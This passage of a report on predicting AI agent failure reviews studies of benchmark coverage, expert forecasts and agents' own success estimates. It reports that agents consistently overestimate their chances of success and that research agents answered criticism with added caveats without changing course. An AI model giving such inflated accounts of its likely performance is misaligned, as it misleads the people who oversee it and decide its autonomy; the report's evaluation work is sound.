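Williams and colleagues suggest publishing forecasts and their later accuracy in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But their forecasts cover kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about tool use. Neither their work nor Anthropic's guidance includes forecasts of how often an agent will fail at a kind of task, such as a database migration.

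### What researchers propose

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) proposes that the agent itself judge a task before starting. The agent estimates which files and steps the task needs, tries the smallest plausible version of the job, and widens its search only if a check fails. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, this matched the 100% success rate of the best alternative at 85% lower cost. The simulator assumed that the agent could always make the edit, so the result is more about wasted effort than failure. The method also needs a check that reliably detects failure, which many of the firm's tickets may lack.

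Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, propose measuring how complex a task an agent can handle in each kind of work and using the result to decide how much freedom to give it. This is close to what the firm needs, but it requires benchmarks that cover the work. They matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations and found that most involved computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%. Public benchmarks would therefore give a law firm few relevant failure rates, though a software firm could use them.

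Borrowed results may also include few attempts at each task. In the public data that Krsteski and Meyer collected, agents attempted each task only 1.2 times on average. That may be enough to estimate a failure rate for a large group of tasks, but not for one task.

### Forecasts from experts

A firm with few logs can ask its engineers to predict which tickets the agent will fail. Little published evidence shows how accurate such forecasts are for particular tasks, and how hard a task looks to people can be a poor guide to whether an agent will fail it. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, all 19 agents failed 12 small programming fixes that human annotators had judged to be less than an hour's work.

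In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors firmly rejected the results. The agents often failed to recognise when a question was properly answered. Anyone who judged these projects mainly by their engineering would have been too optimistic.

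Experts may predict better if they answer specific questions, such as whether the agent will have a reliable way to tell that it has finished. But even people who design difficult tasks professionally test them on agents. For *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had specialists write long engineering tasks, most of which take an agent many hours. They still ran leading agents on each task and rejected the current version if an agent did too well.

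The firm's engineers should write down a probability for each pilot ticket before the agent runs, without seeing one another's answers. The firm can then score their forecasts the same way it scores the forecast from the logs.

### Forecasts from the agent itself

Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed takes little compute and needs no logs, but agents consistently overestimate their chances. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before each run, a model with read-only access to the code estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The study also collected estimates during and after the run. Suvarna and colleagues gave models only the descriptions of command-line tasks. Cole and colleagues asked agents to predict their scores on hidden tests.

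| Model | Timing of forecast | Overestimate, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Before the run | 13 to 15 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before the run | 38 to 41 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the run | 77 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the run | 38 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the run | 34 | Kaddour and colleagues |
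| Average of recent leading models | After the run | 21 | Cole and colleagues |

The tasks differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to compare how accurately the models predict their own success. Cole and colleagues also kept only tasks on which leading agents did poorly, so the overestimates may be larger than they would be on ordinary work. Still, the error is large enough to matter. If GLM-5.2's forecasts were 15 points too optimistic on the firm's tickets, a ticket with a 20% chance of failure would appear to have a 5% chance.

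The firm could correct the average error with a pilot. For the forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex made after its runs, a standard recalibration reduced the average gap between predicted and observed success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. But recalibration couldn't improve the ranking, which had an AUROC of only 0.58.

Forecasts made before the run ranked tasks slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, all three scores could be close to chance. Asking several models didn't solve the problem, because their pre-run predictions of whether a task would succeed matched in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

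The results from Suvarna and colleagues suggest comparing forecasts with a simple baseline, the model's average success rate. GLM-5.2's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 on a benchmark where it succeeded 72.8% of the time. Giving every task a 72.8% chance of success would have scored 0.20 or better. The model also gave itself an 88% chance on a task that it solved in 26 of 32 attempts, which was reasonable. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself the same 88% on that task and failed all 32 times, so the firm would see no difference between the two models if it used these forecasts to choose between them.

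*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how models act on their own estimates of whether they will succeed. The researchers offered each model a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, choosing tasks so that the model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half and began to make money. Its profits rose because it became more cautious, not because it got better at recognising which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even.

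An agent's confidence during a run isn't a dependable substitute for these predictions. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident of success on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Some forecasts that agents make before starting contain no information either. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that one small, untrained agent, tested on 64 simulated household tasks, gave itself exactly a 50% chance before every task when the researchers removed the randomness from its choices.

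An agent's doubts may still be useful. In the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents repeatedly had AI reviewers assess their papers, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance. The human reviewers agreed, but the agents had mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. The firm could add a review when its agent forecasts a low chance of success, but it shouldn't skip a review because the forecast is high. It could also record the agent's forecast for each pilot ticket and keep using these forecasts only if they improve on the ones made from the tickets' features.
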